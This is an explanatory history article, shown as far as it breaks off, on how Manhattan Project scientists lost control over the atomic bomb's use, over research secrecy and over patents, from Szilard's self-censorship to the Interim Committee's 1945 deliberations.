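# How Manhattan Project scientists lost say over the atomic bomb's use

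## What was the Manhattan Project, and who answered to whom?

The Manhattan Project was the US Army programme that built the first atomic bombs. It began in 1942, and General Leslie Groves took charge that September. He was an Army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Three years later, American aircraft dropped two of the project's bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Physicists had proposed the weapon and pressed a slow-moving government to pay for it, but by the summer of 1945 they had almost no say in what happened to it.

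"Say" here covers three kinds of authority. Say over use means deciding whether to drop a bomb, when, and on what. Say over knowledge means deciding who may learn the research results and who may publish them. Say over ownership means holding the patents, the uranium, the plants and the finished weapons. At the start of 1939, no bomb existed, and a physicist working on uranium could publish his findings and patent his inventions like any other scientist.

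### From fission to the Army

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that neutrons (the uncharged particles in an atom's nucleus) could split a uranium nucleus into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated how much energy each split released, and Frisch named the process fission. Each split also releases about two new neutrons. If enough of those split other uranium nuclei, they start a chain reaction, which produces steady heat if it is controlled and can cause an explosion if it isn't.

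Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany when Hitler came to power, conceived of a chain reaction, and of a bomb, while crossing a London street in September 1933, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. Nobody then knew of an element that would sustain a chain reaction. In March 1939, at Columbia University in New York, he and Walter Zinn confirmed that uranium gives off the extra neutrons a chain reaction needs. Szilard feared that German scientists would build a bomb first, and that summer he helped Albert Einstein write to President Franklin Roosevelt to ask for government support. The economist Alexander Sachs took the letter to Roosevelt on 11 October, and Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium. The first government money, $6,000, did not come until February 1940, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history (Gosling,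 2010).

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, a private research body in Washington, wanted scientists to have their own office inside the government. Roosevelt gave him a committee in June 1940 and, a year later, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency whose director reported directly to the President. Bush ran the uranium work from there. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that about ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that it could be ready in roughly two years. Bush took these findings to Roosevelt on 9 October.

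Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and to go no further without permission. He also confined policy to a small Top Policy Group: Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, Bush, and Bush's deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard. Bush and Conant were scientific administrators, but their place in the group had limits. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's 1945 account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth, available online at Atomic Archive, describes a meeting of the group in December 1941. Those present made it clear that international relations belonged to the President and that Bush's part in them was technical liaison. International relations are not quite the same as use in war, but the line between technical advice and policy existed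 six months before the Army came in, so it is hard to argue that scientists ever had a formal say over the bomb's use.

The Army was brought in to build the factories the project needed. In May 1942 Conant judged that five ways of making the bomb's material were about equally likely to work, and that taking all of them to production would cost $500 million. Bush himself negotiated the handover to the Army, and Roosevelt approved it on 17 June 1942. On 13 August the Corps of Engineers, the Army's construction branch, set up the Manhattan Engineer District, named after its first headquarters in New York. Groves took charge on 17 September. In the proposed 1943 budget, the Army had $54 million, and OSRD had about $30 million for university research and pilot plants. The research contracts also passed to the Army on 1 May 1943, the date from which Smyth counts "complete Army control". Gosling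 writes that the change left scientists with "a supporting role in the construction enterprise".

### Why a bomb needed factories

Fissionable material has nuclei that split when neutrons hit them. A bomb needs fissionable material that can also sustain a very fast chain reaction, because a slow one blows the metal apart before releasing much energy. Two substances would work, uranium-235 and plutonium, but in 1942 nobody had more than a trace of either in usable form.

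Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. The two are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them using a difference in weight of about one per cent. One method, electromagnetic separation, sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms bend more sharply, and collectors catch the two streams separately. With the equipment of 1940, a single machine would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram. Another method, gaseous diffusion, forces uranium in the form of a gas through a barrier with millions of microscopic holes per square inch. Lighter molecules get through slightly more readily, so each pass enriches the gas a little, and the plant must repeat the step many times.

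Because the gains were so small, the plants had to be huge. The gaseous diffusion building covered nearly 43 acres. Copper was too scarce to supply the windings for the electromagnetic plant's magnets, so the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead.

Plutonium posed a different problem. It forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor, then called a pile. The design for each production pile required 200 tons of uranium, 1,200 tons of graphite to slow the neutrons, and 75,000 gallons of cooling water a minute. Because plutonium is a separate element, chemists can extract it from the uranium, but they had to enlarge their laboratory process about a billionfold. Uranium fresh from a reactor is also dangerously radioactive, so operators had to run the extraction by remote control from behind thick concrete, watching through periscopes and television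 monitors.

### The sites and the bombs

Most of the project's work took place at four sites. The costs in this table run through the end of 1945 and come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which does not list Chicago separately.

| Site | Work | Main contractors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab), Chicago | Reactor design and plutonium chemistry | University of Chicago | not listed |
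| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating uranium-235; a pilot plant for plutonium | Tennessee Eastman, Union Carbide, DuPont | $1,188 million |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | DuPont | $390 million |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and building the bombs | University of California | $74 million |

Arthur Compton, an American physicist and Nobel laureate, directed the research at Chicago. The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started the first self-sustaining chain reaction there on 2 December 1942, in a racket court under the stands of a sports field. Szilard worked at the Met Lab too. So did James Franck, a German émigré with a Nobel Prize in physics, who led its chemists and whose name is on the best-known of the scientists' protests, written in June 1945. Once construction began in Tennessee and Washington, Chicago mattered less, and its physicists worked mainly as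 consultants to DuPont. Szilard, as the Department of Energy puts it, had "time on his hands" to think about the world after the war. That may partly explain why most of the dissent came from Chicago and so little from Los Alamos.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, opened the Los Alamos laboratory in spring 1943, and his staff settled on two bomb designs. In the uranium bomb, a gun fired one piece of uranium into another. Plutonium would have gone off too early in a gun, so the plutonium bomb used explosives to crush a ball of the metal from all sides. This method was uncertain enough to need a test. The test, codenamed Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945.

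On 6 August an American bomber dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima. It killed 70,000 people at once and, by Gosling's figures, 140,000 by the end of the year. On 9 August a second crew dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki, where 40,000 died at once and 70,000 by January. Japan surrendered on 14 August.

### Who paid and who did the work

The project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, all of it public money. Oak Ridge accounted for 63 per cent, Hanford for 21 per cent, and Los Alamos, the part of the project that most people picture, for 4 per cent. The monthly accounts show spending reaching $2.2 billion, the total that histories often give, only in December 1946, although Gosling dates that sum to the end of the war.

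The physicists were indispensable, but they were a tiny part of the project's workforce, and most of their fellow workers did not know what they were making. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) used the Army's personnel report to find that employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Los Alamos accounted for a couple of thousand people at most on the Army's employment chart. Turnover was high (at Hanford a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month), and the report's chart shows about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that around half a million people, roughly one American in 250, worked on the project before the bombs fell.

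The government paid, and universities and companies did the building and operating under contract. The chemical firm DuPont took part reluctantly. Critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War, and it agreed to work for its costs plus one dollar, promised to leave the bomb business afterwards, and offered its patents to the government. Scientists gave up theirs as well. Picker (2014), a law professor at Chicago, points to an odd passage in the statement Secretary of War Stimson issued after Hiroshima, in which Stimson explained that everyone on the project, "both scientific and industrial", had to assign their inventions in the field to their governments. This left ownership of the inventions with the state rather than with the scientists or the companies that ran the plants.

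The companies got control of the engineering, and the Chicago scientists resented it. They had expected to build the production reactors themselves. When they learned in autumn 1942 that a private firm would do it, some complained that their laboratory was turning into a DuPont subsidiary. Some also objected to DuPont's caution in fitting the Hanford reactor with many more fuel tubes than the physics seemed to require. But when the reactor started up in September 1944, it shut down within two days because xenon, a by-product of fission, was absorbing the neutrons. The spare tubes let the operators load enough extra uranium to overcome the problem.

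### The chain of command

Scientists at Los Alamos answered to group leaders, who answered to division heads, who answered to Oppenheimer. Groves and Conant (1943) set out Oppenheimer's duties in his letter of appointment, *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*. He was to run the scientific work so that it reached, "at the earliest possible dates", the goals a Military Policy Committee would set. He was also to make sure that the civilian staff and their families kept the work secret. The letter does not mention any role for the director or his staff in deciding what the weapon was for.

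Groves ranked above the laboratory directors and ran the whole project from day to day. On paper he worked under the Military Policy Committee, which was chaired by Bush, with Conant as his alternate, and included one general and one admiral. A committee of leading scientists from the OSRD period, including Compton, continued to advise Bush and Groves until it stopped meeting in the autumn of 1943. Its recommendations were not binding, but Groves and Bush usually followed them. According to Smyth's account at Atomic Archive, Groves's duties included arranging for the use of the bombs when the time came. The chain of command continued up through Marshall and Stimson to the President, who was Roosevelt until his death on 12 April 1945 and then Harry Truman. In May Stimson set up an Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy, including the bomb's first use, with four of the project's physicists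 as consultants.

Communication followed the same chain of command. When Roosevelt wanted to thank the scientists in June 1943, he wrote to Groves. In the surviving text, *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* (Roosevelt, 1943), the President calls them "scientists working under your direction", says he is sure they understand why they must work under "very special restrictions", and asks the general to pass on his appreciation. Scientists felt their loss of say over knowledge most directly in those restrictions, although scientists themselves had been the first to withhold papers on fission.

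The scientists could still bargain over the terms of their own work. The letter to Oppenheimer included a plan to make the Los Alamos staff commissioned officers, in January 1944 at the earliest. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists Oppenheimer badly wanted, told him that military discipline was incompatible with research. Rabi declined to join the staff and served as a consultant. Bacher joined on the understanding that he would resign as soon as the laboratory became military. The Army never carried out the plan. Groves needed these men, and he could give way on how they would do physics.

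He stayed in command for sixteen months after the war, while Congress argued over who should succeed him. On 1 January 1947, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Army handed its laboratories, plants and bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a board of five civilians.

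## What had the scientists given up before the bomb existed?

When the AEC took over in 1947, it inherited secrets and patents that in 1939 would have belonged to the scientists who produced them. The scientists had given up most of these by the end of 1944, before the bomb existed. The physicists, not the Army, started this process by proposing secrecy themselves. Leo Szilard pushed hardest for it, though he later objected more strongly than anyone else to the form it took.

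### Physicists censor themselves

Szilard began trying to keep the chain reaction secret before he knew how to produce one. In 1934 he applied for a British patent on the idea. Szilard (1968) explained in *Reminiscences* that an inventor in Britain could keep a patent secret only by assigning it to the government, so he gave it to the Admiralty without payment. He had given up ownership of the patent to keep it secret. American scientists would make roughly the same trade during the war, with less choice.

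On 2 February 1939, weeks after the news of fission, Leo Szilard wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot. He proposed that if uranium turned out to release neutrons, physicists in Britain, France and America should discuss it privately and publish nothing. At Columbia, Isidor Rabi reported that Enrico Fermi's first response to talk of secrecy was "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. According to Szilard, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

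By March both Columbia teams had detected the neutrons. They sent papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to hold them. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian émigré, met Fermi in Washington and argued for holding them indefinitely. Fermi disagreed but said he would accept the majority's wish. Before they left the city, they learned that Joliot's group had already reported the neutrons to *Nature*. Fermi now saw no point in silence. Szilard argued that Joliot would eventually agree to stop publishing, because the Americans could read his results and he couldn't read theirs. George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, decided after a few weeks to publish, partly because he believed the results had already leaked to Illinois. In fact Szilard had told one physicist there, who had promised to keep quiet. The ban bound only those who had agreed to it, so it ended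 when one laboratory in Paris published.

The next attempt went better. In February 1940, with Europe at war, Szilard sent the *Physical Review* his calculations for a reactor of uranium and graphite, again asking it to delay publication. To press the government, he proposed to Einstein that they tell it he would publish the paper unless it asked him not to and took some action on uranium. Roosevelt responded by suggesting another meeting of the uranium committee, and the journal never printed the paper.

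Later that spring Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, and Szilard asked him to withhold the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side. "From that point on, secrecy was on," Szilard recalled. The physicist Gregory Breit then got American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. For a short time physicists themselves decided what could be published about uranium. Withholding the graphite figure probably mattered, because German physicists misjudged the material from their own measurements and relied on heavy water, which was far scarcer.

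### The government takes over the secrets

Some of the same physicists were soon shut out. In spring 1940 Lyman Briggs, the government scientist who chaired the uranium committee, told Alexander Sachs that Szilard and Fermi should not attend its next meeting because the matters were secret. Sachs objected that they were the people doing the work, and in the end they did attend. In June Briggs told a new technical group at its first meeting that it would dissolve when the meeting ended. He explained that if uranium came to nothing, Congress might ask why the government had spent money on the advice of people who were not "American citizens of long standing". Fermi and Szilard were not citizens. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) reproduces an Army intelligence report from that August advising against employing either man on secret work.

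Harold Urey, a chemist at Columbia, had orders not to discuss with the two of them how to produce uranium-235 in quantity. Szilard blamed this restriction for the slow American start. He wrote that it left no physicist in the country able to tell the government that a practicable amount of uranium-235 would make a bomb, and that the work stayed a low priority until British scientists reported this. Szilard was not a neutral witness, but the British report of July 1941 did supply the missing estimate.

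Groves made such orders the rule. Compartmentalization, as the Nuclear Museum describes it, limited each worker's knowledge of the project to what their own task required. Szilard opposed it openly. He finished an eleven-page memorandum called "What is wrong with us?" on 21 September 1942, four days after Groves took charge.

Szilard aimed the memorandum less at the Army than at his colleagues' readiness to go along. Responsibility, he wrote, had passed from the President to Bush, from Bush to Conant and from Conant to Compton, who gave each scientist a task and left him to lead a pleasant life doing it. He argued instead that the people who had originated the weapon had a duty to see that it was ready in time and properly used, and that each of them now had to decide where his responsibility lay. This was an early claim to a say over the bomb's use, but hardly anyone outside the project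 could have read it before the Atomic Energy Commission declassified the memorandum in September 1956.

Within weeks Szilard was close to losing his place altogether. Compton called him in on 26 October, and by the end of that week he was writing *Aide Memoir* (Szilard, 1942), which gives his reasons for changing his relationship with the Met Lab. The same month Groves drafted a letter to the Attorney General that called Szilard an "enemy alien" and suggested that he "be interned for the duration of the war". Hungary was fighting on Germany's side and Szilard was not yet an American citizen, so the label was technically correct. According to the Department of Energy, only a hasty telegram from Compton stopped Groves from sending the letter.

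Groves had Szilard watched instead. When security officers recommended ending the surveillance in June 1943, Groves told them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results", because one letter or telephone call every three months would be enough to pass vital information. It is hard to see how Szilard could have cleared himself by that standard.

Groves gave his side two decades later in an interview with the journalist Stephane Groueff, published by Manhattan Project Voices. He said Conant had warned him that Szilard wanted scientists to run the project and resented Conant and Bush because they weren't nuclear physicists. Groves considered Szilard "a distinct menace to our success", mainly because of his influence on Eugene Wigner, a theoretical physicist whom Groves badly needed. Groves would arrange a lunch in Chicago to keep Wigner happy, but Szilard would appear in Wigner's office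 as soon as Wigner was back at the university. The two would talk in a language no listener could follow, and Wigner would be as suspicious as before.

Groves also argued that scientists would keep looking for something better unless somebody forced them to choose, and that any decision that could delay the bomb had to be made on time, however little data there was. His example was the cooling of the reactors. The Chicago scientists were pursuing four or five methods when he first visited, and in about an hour he eliminated all but two. The example is weaker than he seems to have thought, because he favoured helium and DuPont's investigation later led the project back to water. Szilard wanted 10 to 20 per cent of the scientific staff left free to pursue whatever they thought essential. In February 1944 he drafted a four-part "Proposed Conversation with Bush" on these grievances, with one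 part titled "The Exclusion Principle" and another "Rule by Directives".

### How the government acquired the inventions

The government also sought ownership of atomic inventions in the same years, and it worried first about patent claims by French scientists. Wellerstein recounts in *This Week in Nuclear History* that in March 1942 Bush wrote to the Commissioner of Patents about two American applications from Joliot's group describing a nuclear reactor. Granting them would publish the idea and put it under foreign control, and contesting them could mean discussing atomic energy in open court. The Commissioner's solution was a secrecy order, which forbids an inventor to disclose what an application contains. A law from the First World War, revived and strengthened for the Second, let him issue one. The application then went to "sleep" until the government lifted the order.

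That summer Roosevelt directed that the project be controlled through patents as far as possible. The Army's own account, Manhattan District (1946), explains the method. Some early research contracts contained a "long-form" clause, which let a university or firm patent what its staff invented and required it to give the government only a licence for military use. OSRD replaced this with a "short-form" clause, which let a government officer decide whether to file for a patent and who would own it, and made the change retroactive. Once the Army was awarding the contracts, the patent rights a contractor could count on keeping depended on the kind of work.

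| Work under the contract | Least the contractor kept |
|---|---|
| Research | Nothing |
| Production with substantial research | A non-exclusive licence outside atomic energy |
| Production with some development | The sole licence outside atomic energy |
| Supply of standard products | All its patent rights |

The laboratories where the ideas began therefore had the weakest claim. DuPont, true to its earlier offer, kept no rights at Hanford either.

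Lawyers then had to find the inventions. Captain Robert Lavender, a Navy officer and attorney, ran the patent office in Washington, which had groups at the project's sites. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006) reports that researchers at Los Alamos had to record their discoveries in workbooks that could serve as evidence in court, and that anyone leaving had to declare that he had made no unrecorded inventions. Lavender's staff read notebooks and reports, searched earlier patents and drafted applications. The inventors signed over their rights, often for a symbolic dollar. The physicist Philip Morrison told Wellerstein that he had signed away a patent on the bomb itself and never got his dollar, according to WVIA's *The Rush to Patent the Atomic Bomb*.

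Each application then went to the Patent Office under a secrecy order. One, filed in 1945 for a way to measure how much a gas had corroded nickel, was not granted until 2004. The system fit poorly with compartmentalization because, although most patent lawyers could see only their own compartment's inventions, the finished applications were all kept in one vault and described the technology in terms any engineer could follow.

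According to Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, by January 1947 the office had recorded over 5,600 inventions in 493 subject classes, which led to some 2,100 secret patent applications. The Army, however, counted 2,100 applications approved for filing and about 1,766 filed by the end of 1946, some of them in Britain and Canada.

The government's patent programme was meant to give it a monopoly over the whole atomic field. According to Wellerstein's *Patenting the bomb* (2008), officials also wanted to prevent any scientist or contractor from using ownership of an invention to influence atomic policy. Wellerstein describes the programme as improvised by administrators who had to control a technology that no law yet covered. He doubts that the patents changed the course of history, but the programme did take away one of the few things a scientist could have bargained with.

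### Two inventors who held out

Szilard tried to bargain with his patent rights. On 4 December 1942, two days after the first chain reaction in Chicago, an official asked him to file a patent on it. Szilard first wanted to know what the government would do about inventions he had made before it funded any of the work. Wellerstein thinks he wanted influence over how the project was run. Groves told him to sign over his rights or leave. Szilard signed because he decided he would have even less influence from outside.

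In August 1943 the Military Policy Committee, which supervised Groves, agreed to buy the patents for about $25,000. According to its minutes, MPC (1943), the government might have been able to overturn the patents in court, but only after a long case, and the committee was worried about security and the morale of the other scientists. It wanted a sum that was "sufficient and yet not too much to excite dissatisfaction".

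The contract, in papers from the United States Engineer Office (1944), is dated 1 December 1943 and sets a price of $15,417.60, about sixteen months of Szilard's salary. In return he gave up his title to a patent application, shared with Fermi, on a way of testing graphite for reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) later described the settlement more broadly, as covering inventions he had made before 1 November 1940, the day he went on Columbia's payroll. His Met Lab contract already required him to hand over anything he invented on the job. Turchetti, citing a biographer of Szilard, reports that Szilard limited the price to his expenses plus the customary dollar and insisted that the chain reaction itself was worth much more. When Szilard tried to reopen the matter in the 1950s, the AEC refused, noting that he had had his own lawyer.

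Fermi was in a stronger position because he and his Italian colleagues already held a patent. In Rome in 1934 they had found that paraffin slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to react with nuclei. The American patent on this process was issued in July 1940, and the Chicago reactor depended on slowing neutrons. Fermi and his co-inventor Emilio Segrè expected payment, but secrecy constrained them. Their agent in New York, Gabriello Giannini, was entitled to a share of any proceeds, and they couldn't tell him why the patent had become so valuable without breaking the Espionage Act. They met Lavender at Los Alamos in July 1944 but settled nothing. Fermi would have accepted about $450,000 at the time.

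After the war Bush agreed to a figure of about $900,000, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the claim to the AEC before anyone had paid. In 1949 an AEC lawyer denied that the slow-neutron method had been essential. He also objected that Fermi, who sat on the AEC's General Advisory Committee, was making a claim against a body he advised. Giannini and his attorney sued for $10 million in 1950. Less than a month later Bruno Pontecorvo, another of the inventors, fled to the Soviet Union, and the group's bargaining position collapsed. The AEC paid $300,000 in 1953, which left each inventor with around $28,000 after tax. Fermi had settled for less after years of delay, roughly as Szilard had after an ultimatum.

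### Bohr goes to Roosevelt and Churchill

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had no patents to trade, but his reputation gave him access to leaders whom nobody in Chicago could reach. He had escaped from occupied Copenhagen in autumn 1943 and joined the project as a consultant with the British scientists. Bohr expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb whatever the Americans did. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the project before they had a finished weapon. He hoped this would lead to an agreement on international control, under which an international body would inspect or own uranium, plants and weapons.

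Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who knew both men, took the idea to Roosevelt early in 1944 and left believing that the President wanted Bohr to sound out the British. Churchill met Bohr in London on 16 May for about half an hour, but spent much of it arguing with his own scientific adviser, and Bohr never got to make his case properly. Roosevelt was friendlier when he met Bohr on 26 August, and Bohr left hopeful.

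In September Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a short note rejecting the idea of telling the world about the project as a step towards international control. They also ordered inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians. Churchill wrote to his adviser that Bohr ought to be confined. This was the second time a senior figure had considered locking up a physicist who wanted to be heard.

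Soviet agents had already told Moscow about the project, so Churchill was guarding a secret that the Soviets partly knew. That strengthens Bohr's case for candour, but it doesn't show that Stalin would have accepted inspectors.

### Why did almost nobody leave?

A scientist who couldn't change the policy could still resign. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, resigned in December 1944 and is commonly described as the only scientist there to leave on grounds of conscience. In his 1985 account in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he wrote that he had joined because he feared a German bomb. At a dinner in March 1944, he heard Groves say the weapon's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. He asked to leave late that year, when James Chadwick, the head of the British group, told him the Germans were not working on a bomb.

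Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown disputes this version and believes the British pushed him out, according to Wellerstein (2012) in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality, and his family was trapped in Poland. In late 1944 Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to go home and see Joliot, by then a known Communist. Chadwick could calm the dispute by removing everyone in his group who wasn't British. Rotblat himself had warned in 1985 that he was leaving out "extraneous personal elements" and that these were not unimportant.

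Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, raised a different problem in a comment on the same article. Groves's appointment book is consistent with a dinner in late March, but Rotblat stayed for another eight months. Rotblat's later interviews partly explain the gap. He said the scale of the American effort made him doubt that Germany could match it, but he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. On that account, he left because of the news from Chadwick, and Groves's remark at dinner had little to do with the timing. Rotblat may have wanted to leave at a time when his departure also suited Chadwick.

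Hundreds of other scientists stayed. According to Rotblat, many were simply curious and wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they argued about it. He said others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. He was describing people he had left behind, but other evidence points to further reasons. Groves was not convinced until around the start of December 1944 that there was no German bomb, and Norris writes that Groves tried to limit the news to keep the scientists working. Rotblat also agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not set an example.

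In January 1944, even Szilard urged Bush to speed up the work, according to the Department of Energy. He argued that the public would never grasp what atomic weapons could do, or accept the sacrifices peace would require, unless someone used them in the war. By his own account, he began to ask what the project was for only in spring 1945, when Germany was clearly about to lose.

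## Who decided to use the bomb, and what did the scientific advisers say?

By the time Szilard began asking what the project was for, its leaders had assumed for two years that the United States would use the bomb if it worked. In May 1943 the Military Policy Committee, with Bush and Conant present, discussed where to drop the first one. Most members favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, a Pacific harbour deep enough to make a dud hard to salvage, and one general suggested Tokyo. Stimson and Groves briefed Truman on 25 April 1945, thirteen days into his presidency. In his memorandum for that meeting, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves wrote that he expected the uranium bomb to be ready about 1 August without a full-scale test, and that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

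### Choosing the cities

Groves had set up a Target Committee of officers and scientists that spring. It met on 10 and 11 May in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos, and eight of the twelve people at the opening session were scientists. They included John von Neumann, a mathematician who handled the calculations, and William Penney, a British physicist who estimated the blast's damage and how far away it would kill people.

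Much of the discussion concerned the height at which the bomb should explode. According to the summary by the Target Committee (1945), nobody could predict the force of the explosion well. The estimates were 5,000 or 15,000 tons of TNT for the uranium bomb and 700 to 5,000 tons for the plutonium bomb. A burst 40 per cent below the best height would reduce the damaged area by a quarter, but so would a burst only 14 per cent above it. The committee therefore preferred a burst that was too low to one that was too high, and asked for fuses with four settings, from 1,000 to 2,400 feet.

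The physicist Joyce Stearns presented the list of cities. A month later he signed the Franck Report, which argued against a surprise attack on any of them. He had looked for important targets that were in urban areas more than three miles across, that blast would damage effectively, and that the Air Force was unlikely to bomb before August. Kyoto and Hiroshima got the highest grade. Hiroshima had an army depot and a port, and the surrounding hills would probably focus the blast. Kyoto had a million people and was an intellectual centre, so its residents were "more apt to appreciate the significance of such a weapon". The committee also advised that any small, strictly military target should lie within a much larger area that the blast could damage, in case the crew missed.

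These judgements went well beyond physics. Scientists helped decide that the target should be a city, partly on a theory about the psychology of its inhabitants. But they were acting as Groves's staff, and their superiors could overrule them. Stimson, who knew Kyoto, struck it off as soon as Groves showed him the list. Groves kept proposing it, and Stimson refused each time. Nagasaki was added to the list only in late July.

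### A committee that nobody had asked about use

The Interim Committee held eight meetings between 9 May and 19 July. Stimson chaired it, with his assistant George Harrison as his alternate. The other members were Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton (Arthur's brother and the president of MIT), Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, Assistant Secretary of State William Clayton, and James Byrnes, who represented Truman and would soon be Secretary of State. Three of the eight had worked as scientists or engineers, but all three were now mainly administrators. Arthur Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer advised the committee as its Scientific Panel.

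Accounts differ on whether Stimson wanted the committee's opinion about using the bomb. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* includes the question in the committee's task. But the official remit, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), covers only wartime controls, publicity, and postwar research, controls and legislation. R. Gordon Arneson, the Army lieutenant who took the minutes, told Johnson (1990) in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* that Stimson did not ask about use. Stimson thought that he and Marshall should advise the President on it themselves. The remit's wording supports Arneson, although he was speaking more than forty years later. In an earlier interview, for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he said that the committee took up the question anyway, because scientists kept raising it,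 and reached the conclusion Stimson already held.

Groves said more bluntly that the committee's purpose was "not so much to obtain its advice" as to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not made the decision alone. It seemed a foregone conclusion to Arthur Compton, too, that the United States would use the bomb.

### The meeting of 31 May

The committee met the Scientific Panel on 31 May for just over five hours. Oppenheimer proposed a free exchange of information between countries on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Marshall went further and suggested inviting two Soviet scientists to watch the Trinity test. Byrnes had little interest in approaching the Soviets. According to Arneson, Byrnes carried more weight than any other member because he spoke for the President.

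On 31 May, Lawrence suggested showing the Japanese what the bomb could do before using it on them. *The Interim Committee Report*, a chapter of Gosling's official history, places this discussion over lunch. The minutes cover only 10 a.m. to 1.15 p.m. and 2.15 to 4.15 p.m., so they omit the only discussion of a demonstration that day. The others objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would waste the shock of a new weapon. Arneson remembered another objection, that an explosion in the desert left little behind except some glassy ground. Nobody can have known that on 31 May, six weeks before the Trinity test.

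The objections to a demonstration had some force. A dud in front of invited observers would have been embarrassing, and the plutonium design was still untested. Most of the objections applied to a demonstration over or near Japan that the United States announced in advance, and they did not rule out every other kind. But the committee discussed the idea only once, over lunch, and had not asked anybody to prepare a case for it.

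In September 1944 Bush and Conant wrote to Stimson about the dangers of a postwar arms race, and *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 newspaper report, describes them urging him to demonstrate the bomb to the Japanese before using it against Japan. Eight months later both endorsed an attack without warning.

When the meeting turned to targets, Stimson concluded that they could give no warning and could not concentrate on a civilian area, but should make a deep impression on as many inhabitants as possible. Conant then suggested a vital war plant with a large workforce, "closely surrounded by workers' houses", and Stimson agreed. This allowed the group to name a factory as the target while choosing it for the homes around it. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of the original documents (Burr, 2005), cites the historian Barton Bernstein's view that the agreement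 was an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing.

Marshall, a soldier, was the most cautious adviser that week. On 29 May he had warned of the "opprobrium which might follow from an ill considered employment of such force". History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* identifies Marshall as the only high-level official whose doubts about using the bomb against cities were on record before Hiroshima.

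The minutes also have an item on "undesirable scientists". Groves complained that men of doubtful discretion and uncertain loyalty had plagued the project from the beginning. The meeting agreed that nothing could be done about them until the Army had used the bomb, or at least tested it, and that the project should then get rid of them. The same committee that invited four physicists to speak freely was thus planning to dismiss others. Groves began building his case before the bomb was used. On 4 July he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, asking for information about Szilard (Groves 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence*). Szilard was the project's most persistent critic and plainly among those Groves had in mind.

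On 1 June executives of DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide persuaded the committee that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in the plants needed to make bombs. (The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.) The committee then agreed to recommend using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. It noted that the final choice of target was essentially a military decision. Stimson took this advice to Truman on 6 June, along with a recommendation to keep the bomb secret until after the attack.

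### The Scientific Panel's two pages

Stimson's office also asked the Scientific Panel to comment on the first use of the bomb. By then Arthur Compton had briefed the Met Lab about the committee's work, and a group there under James Franck had written a report asking for a demonstration in an uninhabited place. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied on 16 June with *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, which was less than two pages long. They started from the aims that the bomb's first use should help to bring about "a satisfactory adjustment of our international relations" and that scientists should meet their obligation to the nation to help save American lives.

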